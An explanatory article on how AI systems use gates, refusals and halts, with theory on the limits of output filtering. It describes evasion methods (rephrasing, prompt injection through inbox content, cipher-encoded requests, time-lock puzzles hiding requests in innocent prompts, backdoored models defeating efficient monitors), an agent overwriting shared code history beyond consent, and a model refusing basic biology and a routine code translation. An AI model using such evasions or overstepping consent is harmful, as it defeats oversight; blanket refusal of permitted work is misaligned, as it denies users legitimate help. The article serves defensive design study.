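# Forced stops and refusals in AI systems with open-ended outputs

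## What gates, refusals and halts are, and why open-ended output makes them hard

A large language model is a program trained to produce text a small piece at a time. Companies usually deploy one with other components that can stop it. One component may check a user's request before the model answers, and another may check the answer while the model is still writing it. If the system is an *agent*, meaning that it can also run commands, send messages or spend money, another may check each action before it takes effect. A *gate* is any component that decides whether a request, an output or an action may go ahead. It enforces a *policy*, which is a rule about what the system must not produce or do, and the condition that makes it act is its *trigger*.

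A system *refuses* when it declines a request and *halts* when it stops an answer or task already under way. Its *fallback* is whatever it does instead, such as passing the question to a weaker model or asking a person. The term "refusal" also covers cases where a model declines without any separate gate because its developers trained it to.

A gate can make two kinds of error. A *false block* stops something the policy permits, and a *miss* lets through something it forbids. The difficulty is avoiding both at once. As Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, either error alone is trivial to avoid, because a gate can block everything to prevent misses or pass everything to prevent false blocks.

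### Two examples

An assistant that answers biology questions might serve students, clinicians, laboratory scientists and, occasionally, someone who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous. Its policy forbids help with biological weapons. Stopping a vaccine researcher's question about growing a weakened virus would be a false block, while giving a dangerous technique to someone who presents a weapons project as vaccine work would be a miss. Many questions in this field are *dual-use requests*, whose answers would serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

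OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores for the model's own answers to biology requests, without the gates around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, responded safely to 94.3% of severe requests and avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 95.8% and 91.7%. The newer model made far fewer needless refusals but gave somewhat more unsafe answers. These scores come from chosen test prompts, and error rates in everyday use could be quite different.

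The other example is an office agent that reads a user's inbox, sends email and pays invoices. Its policy forbids payments the user has not authorised and messages that disclose confidential material. Holding up the monthly rent would be a false block by the gate, and letting the agent pay a forged invoice listing a fraudster's account number would be a miss.

The most similar agent that has been measured is Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic. Its "auto mode" checks the agent's riskier actions with a *classifier*, a trained model that judges how likely something is to break a policy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff, and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted. Because 17% of 52 is only about nine actions,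 the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower.

### Four points at which a gate can act

A gate can act on the *request*. For the biology assistant, a classifier reads the question and the system refuses before writing anything. Stopping here takes little compute, but the gate has little information because the answer does not exist yet. For an agent, the request has to include everything that enters the system, because even an email in the inbox can contain instructions. Attackers plant such instructions deliberately, which is called *prompt injection*. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a research design for gating agents, therefore runs one checker on the user's messages and another on whatever the agent's tools return. A separate checker tests whether the user's intent supports any sensitive action that would change something.

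A gate can also act *during the answer*. An innocent-looking question sometimes leads to a dangerous reply, which a classifier can catch by checking the text as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that a classifier may intervene before any output or partway through, and that they should discard the partial text. Stopping partway is a halt as defined above, though Anthropic's software labels both kinds of stop "refusal". For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word, and can intervene while the model is still answering.

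If a system halts partway through a dangerous protocol, the user keeps the part they have already read. To prevent this, OpenAI holds back the text for users it suspects of breaking its policies while it runs a further check. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, these users get a slower response, followed by the answer or, if the check fails, no content.

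The natural point for the office agent to pause is before an action. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate ordinary software, recommends letting the agent do all the safe work it can and pausing only when the next step would create a risk outside the system. The agent can open the invoice and match it to an order without asking. It should always ask immediately before sending a message or confirming a financial transaction, and for a few steps, such as the last one in changing a password, it should hand control to the user. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, so the agent should pause before filling in the bank details unless the user has already approved that use. A line in the invoice reading "approved by the finance director" does not count as permission, because only the user's direct instructions do.

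In January 2025, when commercial agents were still new, OpenAI graded each action of Operator, its browsing agent, by how severe the possible harm was and how easily someone could undo the action. Its example was buying the wrong pair of shoes.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), another research system, puts its gate just before the agent's final reply to avoid the noticeable delay that checks after every tool call would add. This placement also lets the gate judge the whole history of the task. It suits an agent whose product is its reply, but would not suit the office agent, because the payment would already have been made by the time the gate could withhold the message reporting it.

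The last point is the *whole session or service*, where the trigger is a pattern across requests, none of which has to look bad on its own. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in one session. If a customer organisation's requests repeatedly reach OpenAI's high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. It can also cut off a single end user instead of the whole organisation. A milder option, described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model, is to train the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

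### Refusals by the model, refusals by a classifier, and errors

Someone who asks the biology assistant a question and gets nothing useful back may have run into any of several quite different events. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* separate them by what the application receives:

| What ended the answer | What the application receives |
|---|---|
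| The model declined in its own words | Ordinary text, like any other answer |
| A safety classifier intervened | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a policy category such as "bio" |
| The input failed a validation or copyright check | An error code |
| The answer reached its length limit | A successful response that Anthropic's software marks as cut off |
| The user sent too many requests, or a server failed | An error code |

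Sending the same request to the same model later will probably work after a server fault, but after a classifier's refusal it will probably produce another refusal. Anthropic therefore recommends using a different model after a classifier's refusal, and its automatic fallback responds only to these refusals, not to overload or server errors. Developers who monitor only error rates will not notice refusals. The software also doesn't mark the model's own refusals, so a program has to read the text to detect them.

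None of this is universal. In OpenAI's interface, a cybersecurity block can arrive as an error code, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer. Even in Anthropic's design, a technical fault can look like a refusal, because the user gets the original refusal back if the fallback model is overloaded. The reliable way to distinguish these cases is by cause: the model declined, a separate component stopped it because of the content, or a technical fault occurred.

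The distinction between the model and the separate classifier matters most for safety. A *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a system to get past its safeguards, may stop the model from refusing without changing the classifier's decision. OpenAI trains the two separately so that they are less likely to fail on the same input.

### Why open-ended output changes the problem

A metal press has a ram that moves up and down, and the event to prevent is the ram closing while someone's hand is underneath. An engineer can identify that event in advance and fit a sensor that cuts the drive. Nothing a user says can make the press move in a new way. A stopped press is also usually safe, unlike an AI agent stopped between two linked payments.

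A language model's output is *open-ended*, meaning that its range is too large and varied for anyone to list the harmful outputs beforehand. The same dangerous protocol can appear as numbered steps, as dialogue in a story, in Hungarian, as computer code, or in pieces across ten conversations that each look like coursework. Amer and colleagues note that forbidden outputs often get through after a user rephrases the prompt to get them. OpenAI tells users that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed, which is correct as policy because the policy concerns what an answer would enable. But the gate has to infer that from the words, or from the activations behind them, so rewording can change whether the gate acts.

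The opposite problem is that the same words can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. "Yes, please use the new account number" is harmless in a customer's note to a known supplier, but in a reply to a forged invoice it completes a fraud. In a programming example from Anthropic, uploading code is routine if it goes to the team's private store but a leak if it goes to a public one, so Anthropic's classifier now checks the destination first. OpenAI also singles out severe scenarios in which the risk comes from the broader context and not from any explicit request.

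At first, actions look more like the press, because software can recognise a distinct operation such as "make a payment". Amer and colleagues show that a gate can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly, provided that it observes every action and can stop each one. They also show that this fails when the harm lies in what the agent writes rather than in the act of writing it. Sending an email, for example, is a single recognisable action, but the email's contents can be anything. Similarly, the user of the office agent wants to forbid only the wrong payments, not all of them.

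A gate built for text does not necessarily work for actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a short command that deletes everything on a computer. Llama Guard, a widely used text classifier, would classify the command based on the wording around it, although what matters is that nobody can undo the deletion.

### Forbidden lists, permitted lists and learned judgement

A *forbidden list* stops what is on it and lets everything else through. It is fast, anyone can inspect it, and if the policy is "never print these phrases", a simple program can enforce it without error. But hardly any policy that people care about has that form. A biology assistant with a list of dangerous pathogens will let through a question about "the organism in the paper I pasted above", even if that organism is on the list, and will stop a history student who asks about the anthrax letters of 2001.

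A *permitted list* does the opposite and stops whatever is not on it. For an agent this is usually the better starting point, and OpenAI advises developers to list the websites and actions their agent should use and block everything else. It is unworkable for open-ended text, because an assistant restricted to approved sentences could not write anything new. Even for actions, a permitted list fails when an item on it is itself open-ended. Many Claude Code users, tired of approving commands one at a time, had permitted every command that starts the Python programming language, and through Python an agent can do nearly anything the computer can do. Anthropic now suspends such rules in auto mode by checking them against a forbidden list of rules known to be too broad, and it concedes that any such list will be incomplete.

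*Learned judgement* means a classifier, which can judge items that nobody listed. Claude Code's classifier judges an action by its likely effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier assesses the contents of the script rather than the harmless-looking command that starts it. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors about consent. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to some code, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier correctly identifies the overwriting as dangerous but wrongly treats the vague request as permission for it. The same mistake could occur with the office agent if a user writes "sort out the overdue invoices" and one of those invoices is in dispute. Anthropic reports that it tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed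 its drawbacks.

Each method fails on different cases, so working systems combine them. Claude Code allows actions on a permitted list, such as reading files, without further checks. It also lets the agent edit files inside the current project, and it sends all other actions to the classifier. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some categories of action, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination, regardless of what the user has asked for.

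### Three questions for any design

The builder of such a gate must decide when it should stop the system, how much certainty that requires, and what the system should do next. These decisions depend on one another. OpenAI's cybersecurity gates for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but they also cause more friction for harmless users. OpenAI reduces this friction by letting people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. In Claude Code, a blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. A false block therefore usually leads to just one retry, so the gate can block on weaker evidence.

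For the office agent's payments, the fallback is to ask the user, which takes so little effort that OpenAI's rule is to confirm every financial transaction, even when nothing looks suspicious. If the same agent runs overnight, there is nobody to ask. When Claude Code runs unattended and reaches its limit of blocked actions, Anthropic has it end the process.

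## What a gate can guarantee when harms cannot be listed

The biology assistant's policy forbids help with biological weapons, but nobody can list beforehand every text that would give such help. In November 2026, Amer and colleagues proved a theorem about when a gate can still stop everything a policy forbids and nothing it allows. If a model can emit any finite string of characters, such a gate exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can take any output, finish in a finite time, and correctly report whether the policy forbids it.

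In the theorem, a policy is a set of forbidden strings, and a gate is any computer program that takes a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict. The gate could be a keyword list, a trained classifier or another language model. If the policy is undecidable, a more capable gate may make fewer errors in practice, but no gate can be *exact*, which would mean blocking every forbidden output and allowing all others.

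### Decidable and undecidable policies

"Never print any of these 500 phrases" is a decidable policy because a program can read the output once from left to right, compare it with the phrases, and stop at the end. Such rules can also consider a little context, for example by banning a word unless a particular word immediately follows it.

Some rules instead concern what an output does, such as "never write a program that would delete the user's files when run". Searching the text for a delete command is not enough to enforce this rule, because the command may be in a part of the program that never runs, or the program may assemble it while running. Running the program in isolation for an hour can reveal a deletion that happens in that time, but not one that would happen later.

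This difficulty is the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Telling whether a program will break the deletion rule is at least as hard. Take any program M and write a new program that simulates M and then, if M finishes, deletes the files. The new program breaks the rule exactly when M finishes, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program breaks the rule would also solve the halting problem.

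Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the same argument to any rule that judges programs purely by their behaviour, as long as it forbids some behaviours and permits others. Amer and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of the actions a program performs while running, because the original concerned the results a program returns, and a program can do damage without returning a result. They also point out that someone who runs a harmful program for long enough will eventually see the harm, but no procedure can confirm every safe program as safe. Adding a time limit makes the rule decidable. To enforce "never write a program that deletes files in its first million steps", a gate can run the program for a million steps and check whether it deletes any files.

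Nobody has proved that the biology assistant's policy, which concerns harm that works through a human reader, is undecidable. Amer and colleagues prove undecidability only for an idealised reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they say that this is not a theorem about persuasion. Decidability is also defined only for a definite set of strings, and "help with biological weapons" is far too vague to specify one. The case for expecting a gate to make errors on this policy rests mostly on the policy's vagueness and on how gates have performed so far.

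### The proof

One direction takes a sentence: if an algorithm decides the policy, use that algorithm as the gate.

For the other direction, suppose an exact gate exists. The gate takes a prompt as well as an output, so deciding whether the policy forbids a string *w* requires first finding a prompt that can produce *w*. Running the model on every prompt with every possible outcome of its random choices, in a fixed order, will eventually find one, because the model can emit any string. Given that prompt and *w*, the exact gate returns the correct verdict. This procedure works for every string, so the policy is decidable. The search would be extremely slow, but decidability sets no limit on time.

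If the policy is undecidable, every gate gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. If a gate were wrong on only finitely many, adding a list of those outputs with the right verdicts would produce a gate that decides the policy, which is impossible. A gate that eliminates either misses or false blocks must therefore make infinitely many errors of the other kind.

Amer and colleagues also rule out some obvious workarounds. Adding randomness does not help, because any randomised gate will be wrong at least half the time on some output. Dropping the gate and training the model to write only permitted text does not help either. For a policy like the deletion rule, if a model never emits a forbidden string, there are also infinitely many permitted strings it cannot emit. Auditing is limited too, because if a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can determine from an arbitrary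 gate's code whether the gate has any misses. People can still prove that particular gates have no misses, most easily for a gate that blocks everything.

### Watching actions one at a time

The deletion rule is much easier to enforce if the gate monitors the program as it runs and stops it when its next action would be a deletion, rather than predicting from the program's text what it will do. Such a gate can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly, because it doesn't have to predict anything.

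Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a mechanism that can only watch a program's steps and terminate it can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows up in a finite stretch of behaviour that nothing afterwards can repair. The mechanism can't enforce other rules because it has no information about the future. If a bad-looking start could still turn out well, stopping there would end a legitimate run, and carrying on would risk a violation.

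Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The gate needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it terminates the program if the program tries to send a message in the second state. For the office agent, the rule might be that it cannot email anyone outside the company once it has opened the payroll file. Defining "send" is the hard part. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that the definition has to cover them all. An agent that can run commands and fill in web forms has a great many ways to send one.

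Some reasonable policies are not safety properties, such as the policy that a customer who has paid must eventually receive the service. The service might still come however long the customer has waited, so no finite stretch of behaviour proves a violation. Once the seller has taken the money, a gate can block every action except providing the service, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

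A gate that can only stop the program can't enforce a deadline measured in seconds, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. This holds even though "service within 60 seconds of payment" is a safety property, since a violation is plain after 60 seconds. The gate can enforce a deadline that counts the program's own steps, because the count stops when the program does.

Leaks of information are harder still to prevent. Suppose the office agent's emails must reveal nothing about salaries. An email reveals something if the agent would have written it differently had the salaries been different, and this cannot be determined from a single run. A gate can instead enforce a stricter rule that also rules out leaks, such as allowing no email after the agent reads the payroll file. Schneider notes that being too strict never violates a safety property, although it also stops runs that the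 original policy allowed.

### Holding actions back, and actions that cannot be undone

A gate could hold back a program's actions or insert actions of its own, as well as stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a monitor that can do this in *Edit Automata* (2003). Their 2005 paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that such monitors can enforce every safety property they could reasonably be asked to enforce, and some policies that are not safety properties.

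The method resembles a database transaction. The monitor queues the program's actions, lets the program continue as if they had happened, and releases them once the whole sequence is in order. This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when everything done so far is in order at infinitely many points. An example is the rule that a run containing any action must eventually include an audit. A monitor that could only terminate the program would have to either stop it before the audit or let its actions take effect without a guarantee that the audit will follow.

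The method can fail when obligations overlap. If a program must eventually close every resource it opens, but always opens the next before closing the previous one, some resource is always open and the gate can never release the queue. Ligatti and colleagues found that an edit automaton can enforce this rule for one resource but not for two.

Another of their limits matters more for AI agents. A monitor can simulate an action only if nothing outside its control has to respond. It cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then block the email. The same is true of most of the office agent's tasks.

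Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, therefore analyses gates for actions that nobody can undo. The gate must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect. Ray requires that no forbidden sequence of actions ever takes effect and that the gate never interferes with a run that would have complied anyway. The theorem is that such a gate exists exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can compute, from the actions so far and whatever facts it receives, whether the sequence is still acceptable. (The policy must also permit at least one run.)

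Ray illustrates the limit with an assistant that makes payments under the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When a payment comes up, the gate has to choose:

- If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation was about to follow.
- If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the money has gone.

Replacing the payment with some other action would also interfere, and replacing it with an equivalent payment changes nothing. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but this works only if the payment can be delayed. If the confirmation has to quote the bank's receipt, it cannot exist until the payment has gone through.

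In practice, the solution is usually to change the policy to one a gate can enforce. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by keeping a simple record of what the user has confirmed. OpenAI's rule that an agent should ask immediately before each financial transaction has this form.

Ray's assistant also has three policies that are all safety properties, but some are harder to enforce than others. The first caps the total it may transfer to any recipient in a day, and the second forbids it to send anything after the user revokes its access. A running total and a flag are enough to enforce these exactly, given a trustworthy clock. The third forbids emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. Checking the list is easy, but only a fallible classifier can judge whether a text contains personal information. Ray's guarantee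 assumes that this judgment is correct, and a separate part of the paper deals with the trade-off between misses and false blocks when it may be wrong.

A gate can also enforce rules that nobody fully understands. Ray shows that if the rule language is rich enough, no algorithm can determine whether a given set of rules could ever block anything. Two counters that the rules can raise, lower and compare with zero are enough, because they can simulate any computer. If the counters only go up and the rules compare each one only with fixed limits, an algorithm can do the check. That restricted language still covers spending caps, quotas and revoked access, which seems a good reason not to use a richer one without a specific need.

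### How far the premises hold

Real models have a maximum output length, so they cannot emit every string. This is the most obvious objection to Amer and colleagues' theorem. A length limit leaves only finitely many forbidden outputs, and any finite set is decidable, so in principle the gate could be a lookup table.

Nobody could write the table, though, because for answers of exactly 1,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model emits), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would need 10<sup>5000</sup> entries. A single entry can also be very hard to fill in. For example, a short program might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and delete the user's files if it finds one. Classifying that program correctly would require settling the conjecture. More generally, Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy no algorithm can take a length limit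 and produce the correct gate for that limit. They add that this does not show that the exact gate for any particular system is unavailable or takes a lot of resources. The theorem therefore leaves open what resources a very good gate would need for a real system.

Another objection is that infinitely many errors need not matter, because the theorem is about the number of strings, and infinitely many strings can have a tiny total probability of coming up. Amer and colleagues agree, and show that for any probability distribution over outputs, there is a gate with no misses and an arbitrarily low rate of false blocks. Such a gate passes the permitted outputs in a finite set that accounts for, say, 99.9% of use, and blocks everything else. The theorem therefore sets no minimum for measured error rates, such as the 0.4% of harmless actions that Claude Code's classifier blocked. However, someone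 has to label the finite set correctly, and no general algorithm can do this for an undecidable policy.

A low average error rate is less reassuring when somebody is looking for the errors. Suppose an adversary is behind a fraction α of all uses, gets a forbidden output past the gate with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ each time. Then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however low the error rate on ordinary use. As an invented example, if one use in 100,000 comes from an adversary who succeeds a tenth of the time and causes $10 million of damage with each success, the expected loss is $10 per use, which would be ruinous for most services. This bound does not depend on undecidability, so it also applies to a decidable policy with an imperfect gate.

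A gate can enforce some useful policies exactly. Examples are rules about banned phrases, named actions, and programs that are certain to finish within a number of steps the gate can calculate from their text. A gate can also require evidence. Schneider describes *proof-carrying code*, in which each program comes with a proof that it obeys the policy. Checking a proof is a routine computation even when finding it was not. If the checker works correctly, such a gate has no misses, but it blocks every safe program that comes without a proof. These are the false blocks that, by the theorem, must exist somewhere. This may still be a good arrangement where somebody can produce the proofs.

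### Harm that depends on what the reader can decode

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied Rice's theorem to model outputs but accepted that it does not strictly cover outputs of bounded length. They therefore added an argument that does, which starts from the observation that encrypting a forbidden text does not make it harmless if the recipient can decrypt it.

Suppose the policy permits some strings up to a given length and forbids others. Take a permitted string, such as a bread recipe, and a forbidden one, such as a protocol for making a toxin. Some reversible code turns the protocol into the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can apply any code the user describes, so the recipe might be the protocol in disguise. If the user knows the code, the recipe should be forbidden too. The gate cannot detect which codes the user knows, and the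 same reasoning applies to every other permitted string, so a policy that forbids any string must forbid all of them.

This is consistent with the point about lookup tables. As Amer and colleagues explain, their own policy is a fixed set of strings, whereas the policy here depends on what the recipient can decode, which no table of strings can contain.

In its most general form, the argument is not very worrying in practice. A key made specially to turn a bread recipe into a toxin protocol already contains the protocol, so a user who has it learns nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker usually cannot know the output in advance and has to use a general-purpose code such as a cipher. In their example, the user sends a question with every letter shifted along the alphabet, along with instructions for decoding it and encoding the answer. The answer then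 looks like gibberish, which a gate could block, though it would also block some legitimate encoded data.

The gate could also check the prompt for instructions to encode the answer. Glukhov and colleagues reply that these instructions can themselves be a program, and that the only general way to find out what a program does is to run it. In 2023, a model might also have made mistakes when applying a complicated encoding. Glukhov and colleagues expected tools for running code to remove that obstacle, and agents now have such tools as standard. Restricting the model to a set of approved answers would restore the guarantee, but the system would no longer be open-ended.

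### Gates that exist but are too slow to run

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some models, no gate on the prompt can work if it runs much faster than the model itself. Developers usually want a gate to use little compute. If a gate had to be as powerful as the model, they would also have to ask why anyone should trust the gate more than the model.

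The argument relies on a *time-lock puzzle*, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter multiplies two large secret primes *p* and *q* to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and asks for the result of squaring it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. The answer is $r^{2^t} \bmod n$. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do all *t* squarings one after another, so more computers do not help. The setter can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent $2^t$ to its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

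Suppose *p* = 5, *q* = 7, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5. Starting from 2, squaring five times and keeping the remainder after division by 35 each time gives 4, 16, 11, 16 and 11. The shortcut first divides $2^5$, or 32, by 24, which leaves 8. It then divides $2^8$, or 256, by 35, which also leaves 11. The shortcut saves almost no work in this example, but nearly all of it when *t* is a billion.

To attack the gate, someone encrypts a harmful request with the answer to such a puzzle as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a prompt that looks innocent. A language model chooses each word partly by drawing random numbers, and an encrypted message looks just like random numbers. So the attacker takes a small model that writes harmless prompts and feeds it the hidden message in place of its random numbers. The target model recovers the numbers from the resulting prompt, solves the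 puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A gate that doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

The argument's weak point is its target model, which Ball and colleagues built for the proof. The model searches every prompt for a hidden message, which they concede is contrived. An ordinary model would do so only if something in the prompt told it to, and the gate could detect that instruction. So the theorem refutes the claim that a low-compute gate on prompts can protect every model. It is much weaker evidence about a model whose developer has good reason to think it has no such hidden behavior. Ball and colleagues reply that flaws in cryptography that look artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016, through a weakness that had looked like a theoretical edge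 case. That is a reason to take the construction seriously, but it gives no estimate of how likely such a model is.

Stronger results hold for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that the attacker can use, then under standard cryptographic assumptions no gate that runs in a practical amount of time can detect the harmful prompts, even if the gate is more powerful than the model. A model with a deliberate backdoor would fit this description.

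A related theorem applies to gates on outputs. Ball and colleagues construct a model whose harmful outputs no efficient gate can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the gate runs for longer than the model. An output counts as harmful here if it eventually turns out to have bad consequences in the world, which neither the model nor the gate can look up. The construction hides the harm behind a puzzle that takes too long for any efficient gate to solve. Ball and colleagues accept that outputs are easy to gate when their harmfulness is easy to judge. The theorem therefore seems most relevant to outputs with obscure consequences, such as their example of a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. It is less relevant to a weapons protocol that a reader could follow, because a gate can be built to read at least as well as the person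 it is meant to stop.

Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that nobody can make a system safe by attaching separate judgement to an untrusted intelligence. This is partly a criticism of a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use a "Scientist AI", which explains the world but pursues no goals, as a guardrail for agents. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the agent if the guardrail is as capable. One possible answer is that the guardrail might be good at judging plans but have no ability or inclination to carry them out.

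The broad conclusion goes further than the theorems. They show that some models defeat every efficient outside gate, but not that deployed models do. They also cover only gates without access to the model's internals, which excludes gates that read its activations, as OpenAI's do for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the construction for prompts, the target model has to decrypt the harmful request before it can answer, so the decrypted request is presumably somewhere in its activations. Whether a probe would recognise it there is an empirical question.

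### What developers and regulators can ask for instead

Amer and colleagues advise against writing a policy as "the system must never output X" if it defines harm by meaning or effect, because no gate that inspects outputs can be relied on to meet that requirement exactly. They recommend that the policy instead state a tolerated error rate, the distribution of use over which that rate applies, and the adversary the gate must withstand. It should also specify who reviews the cases the gate gets wrong.

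The biology assistant's developers might promise that the gate will miss no more than 1% of forbidden requests in a sample that resembles last month's traffic. They would need a separate limit on what ten specialists can extract in a week of trying, because good performance on ordinary traffic is little evidence of what determined specialists could do. The office agent's developers can make an absolute guarantee that no payment goes out without a recorded confirmation, provided that every payment passes through the gate, but they cannot make the same guarantee that no email misleads a customer.

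Ray asks for similar disclosures about gates on agents. Developers should state which rules the gate enforces, which outside facts it trusts, their target rates of misses and false blocks, what data they used to set the gate, and how much manipulation it can withstand. They should also say whether the agent can tell that the gate has blocked it, since knowing this can change what the agent does next.

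Blocking more outputs can keep a gate compliant with its policy without making it safe. Under a safety property in Schneider's sense, extra blocking can never cause a violation, so a gate that blocks everything complies perfectly. But Amer and colleagues argue that a blocked output might have been a warning, a remedy, or an unfamiliar idea that somebody needed to notice a danger. If the biology assistant refuses a vaccine researcher, for example, the refusal may delay protection against the kind of pathogen the policy is about.

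Suppose a developer promises that the gate blocks every forbidden output and never withholds a permitted output whose absence would cause harm. If the promise must hold whichever permitted output turns out to be indispensable, the gate must pass every permitted output as well as block every forbidden one. No such gate exists when the policy is undecidable and the model can emit any string. The developer might be able to keep a weaker promise, for example that some useful answer to each important need gets through, because several answers can often serve the same need.

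The theorem counts the permitted outputs that a cautious gate must block, but those outputs could all be worthless, so it does not prove that over-blocking does serious harm in any actual system. Amer and colleagues argue that somebody has to check whether the blocked outputs had value, which is difficult because users seldom find out what they did not receive. A gate might even block criticism that would have exposed a fault in its own policy. Amer and colleagues therefore want people to be able to challenge refusals through a route that does not depend on what the gate lets through.

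## Triggers that do not depend on a list of harms

A list of forbidden wording can miss even harms that its writers anticipated. In *Enmo Safety*, K. S. Khan and colleagues (2026) wrote keyword rules for ten categories of harm and for common jailbreak phrasings. The rules flagged 38.7% of attack prompts, but only 0.4% after simple obfuscation. Cleaning up the text before matching raised the figure to 45.8%.

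Six other kinds of trigger don't need a list of harmful outputs. They depend on a request's subject, how unfamiliar the request is, the risk built up over a conversation, the user's identity, the size of an action's effects, or a person's decision to stop.

### The subject of the request

A subject-wide trigger blocks a whole field, or the advanced part of one, without judging whether each answer would do harm. Anthropic uses such triggers on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, and on the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the areas they cover:

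- offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware or building tools for attacks
- much of dual-use biology, including virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design
- a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or the infrastructure for training across many machines
- attempts to extract the model's own reasoning

The system does not answer attempts to extract the reasoning. In the other areas, it can pass the request to a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus family.

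At launch, the gates blocked almost all biology. Anthropic made the area this broad because useful and dangerous work in the field often look alike. As *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxic components of snake venom.

凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes The Verge's tests of Fable 5 that week. Fable 5 would not describe a cell membrane, give the causes of hay fever or explain how asthma drugs work, though it occasionally answered "What is DNA?" It discussed chemistry more readily, including the use of chlorine gas as a weapon. Whether a question was blocked depended much more on its subject than on its danger. Anthropic retuned the biology gate in August 2026, and far fewer everyday health and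 school questions now trigger it, but professional work in virology or molecular design still does.

The subject of a request can also be hard to determine. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable to plan the translation of a program called salmon from C++ to Rust. Biologists use salmon to estimate gene activity from RNA-sequencing data. The gate immediately rejected the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. The translation would not have given anyone new knowledge of biology, but a detailed description of the program presumably contained a lot of genomics.

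Fable's gates check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, material from connected services and its memory of earlier conversations. This helps when the dangerous part of a request is in an attachment. But someone who asks Fable to tidy a folder could also trigger the biology gate because one file is a virology paper. A user who switches back to Fable after a block may trigger the same gate again because the original request is still in the conversation.

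A subject-wide trigger replaces an endless list of harmful outputs with a short list of subjects, but it misses harm in any subject its designers left out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used earlier Claude models to write guidance software for rockets. Existing safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. Anthropic has since added classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives.

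How broad a trigger should be also depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back to another model, while the more capable Opus 5.5 has biology gates similar to Fable's.

### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain answers

A gate can also act when a task is likely to be beyond the system's abilities. Two established methods estimate this, and they measure different things.

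In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when it is confident enough, and otherwise abstains. Suppose the office agent sorts invoices into genuine and forged, a mistake costs $200 on average, and asking the user takes $2 worth of their time. The agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 2/200, or 1%. C. K. Chow worked out the general form of this rule in 1970. Engineers describe the result by the system's *coverage*, the share of cases it handles alone, and its *selective risk*, the error rate on those cases. If the agent handles 900 of 1,000 invoices and gets nine wrong, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 1%.

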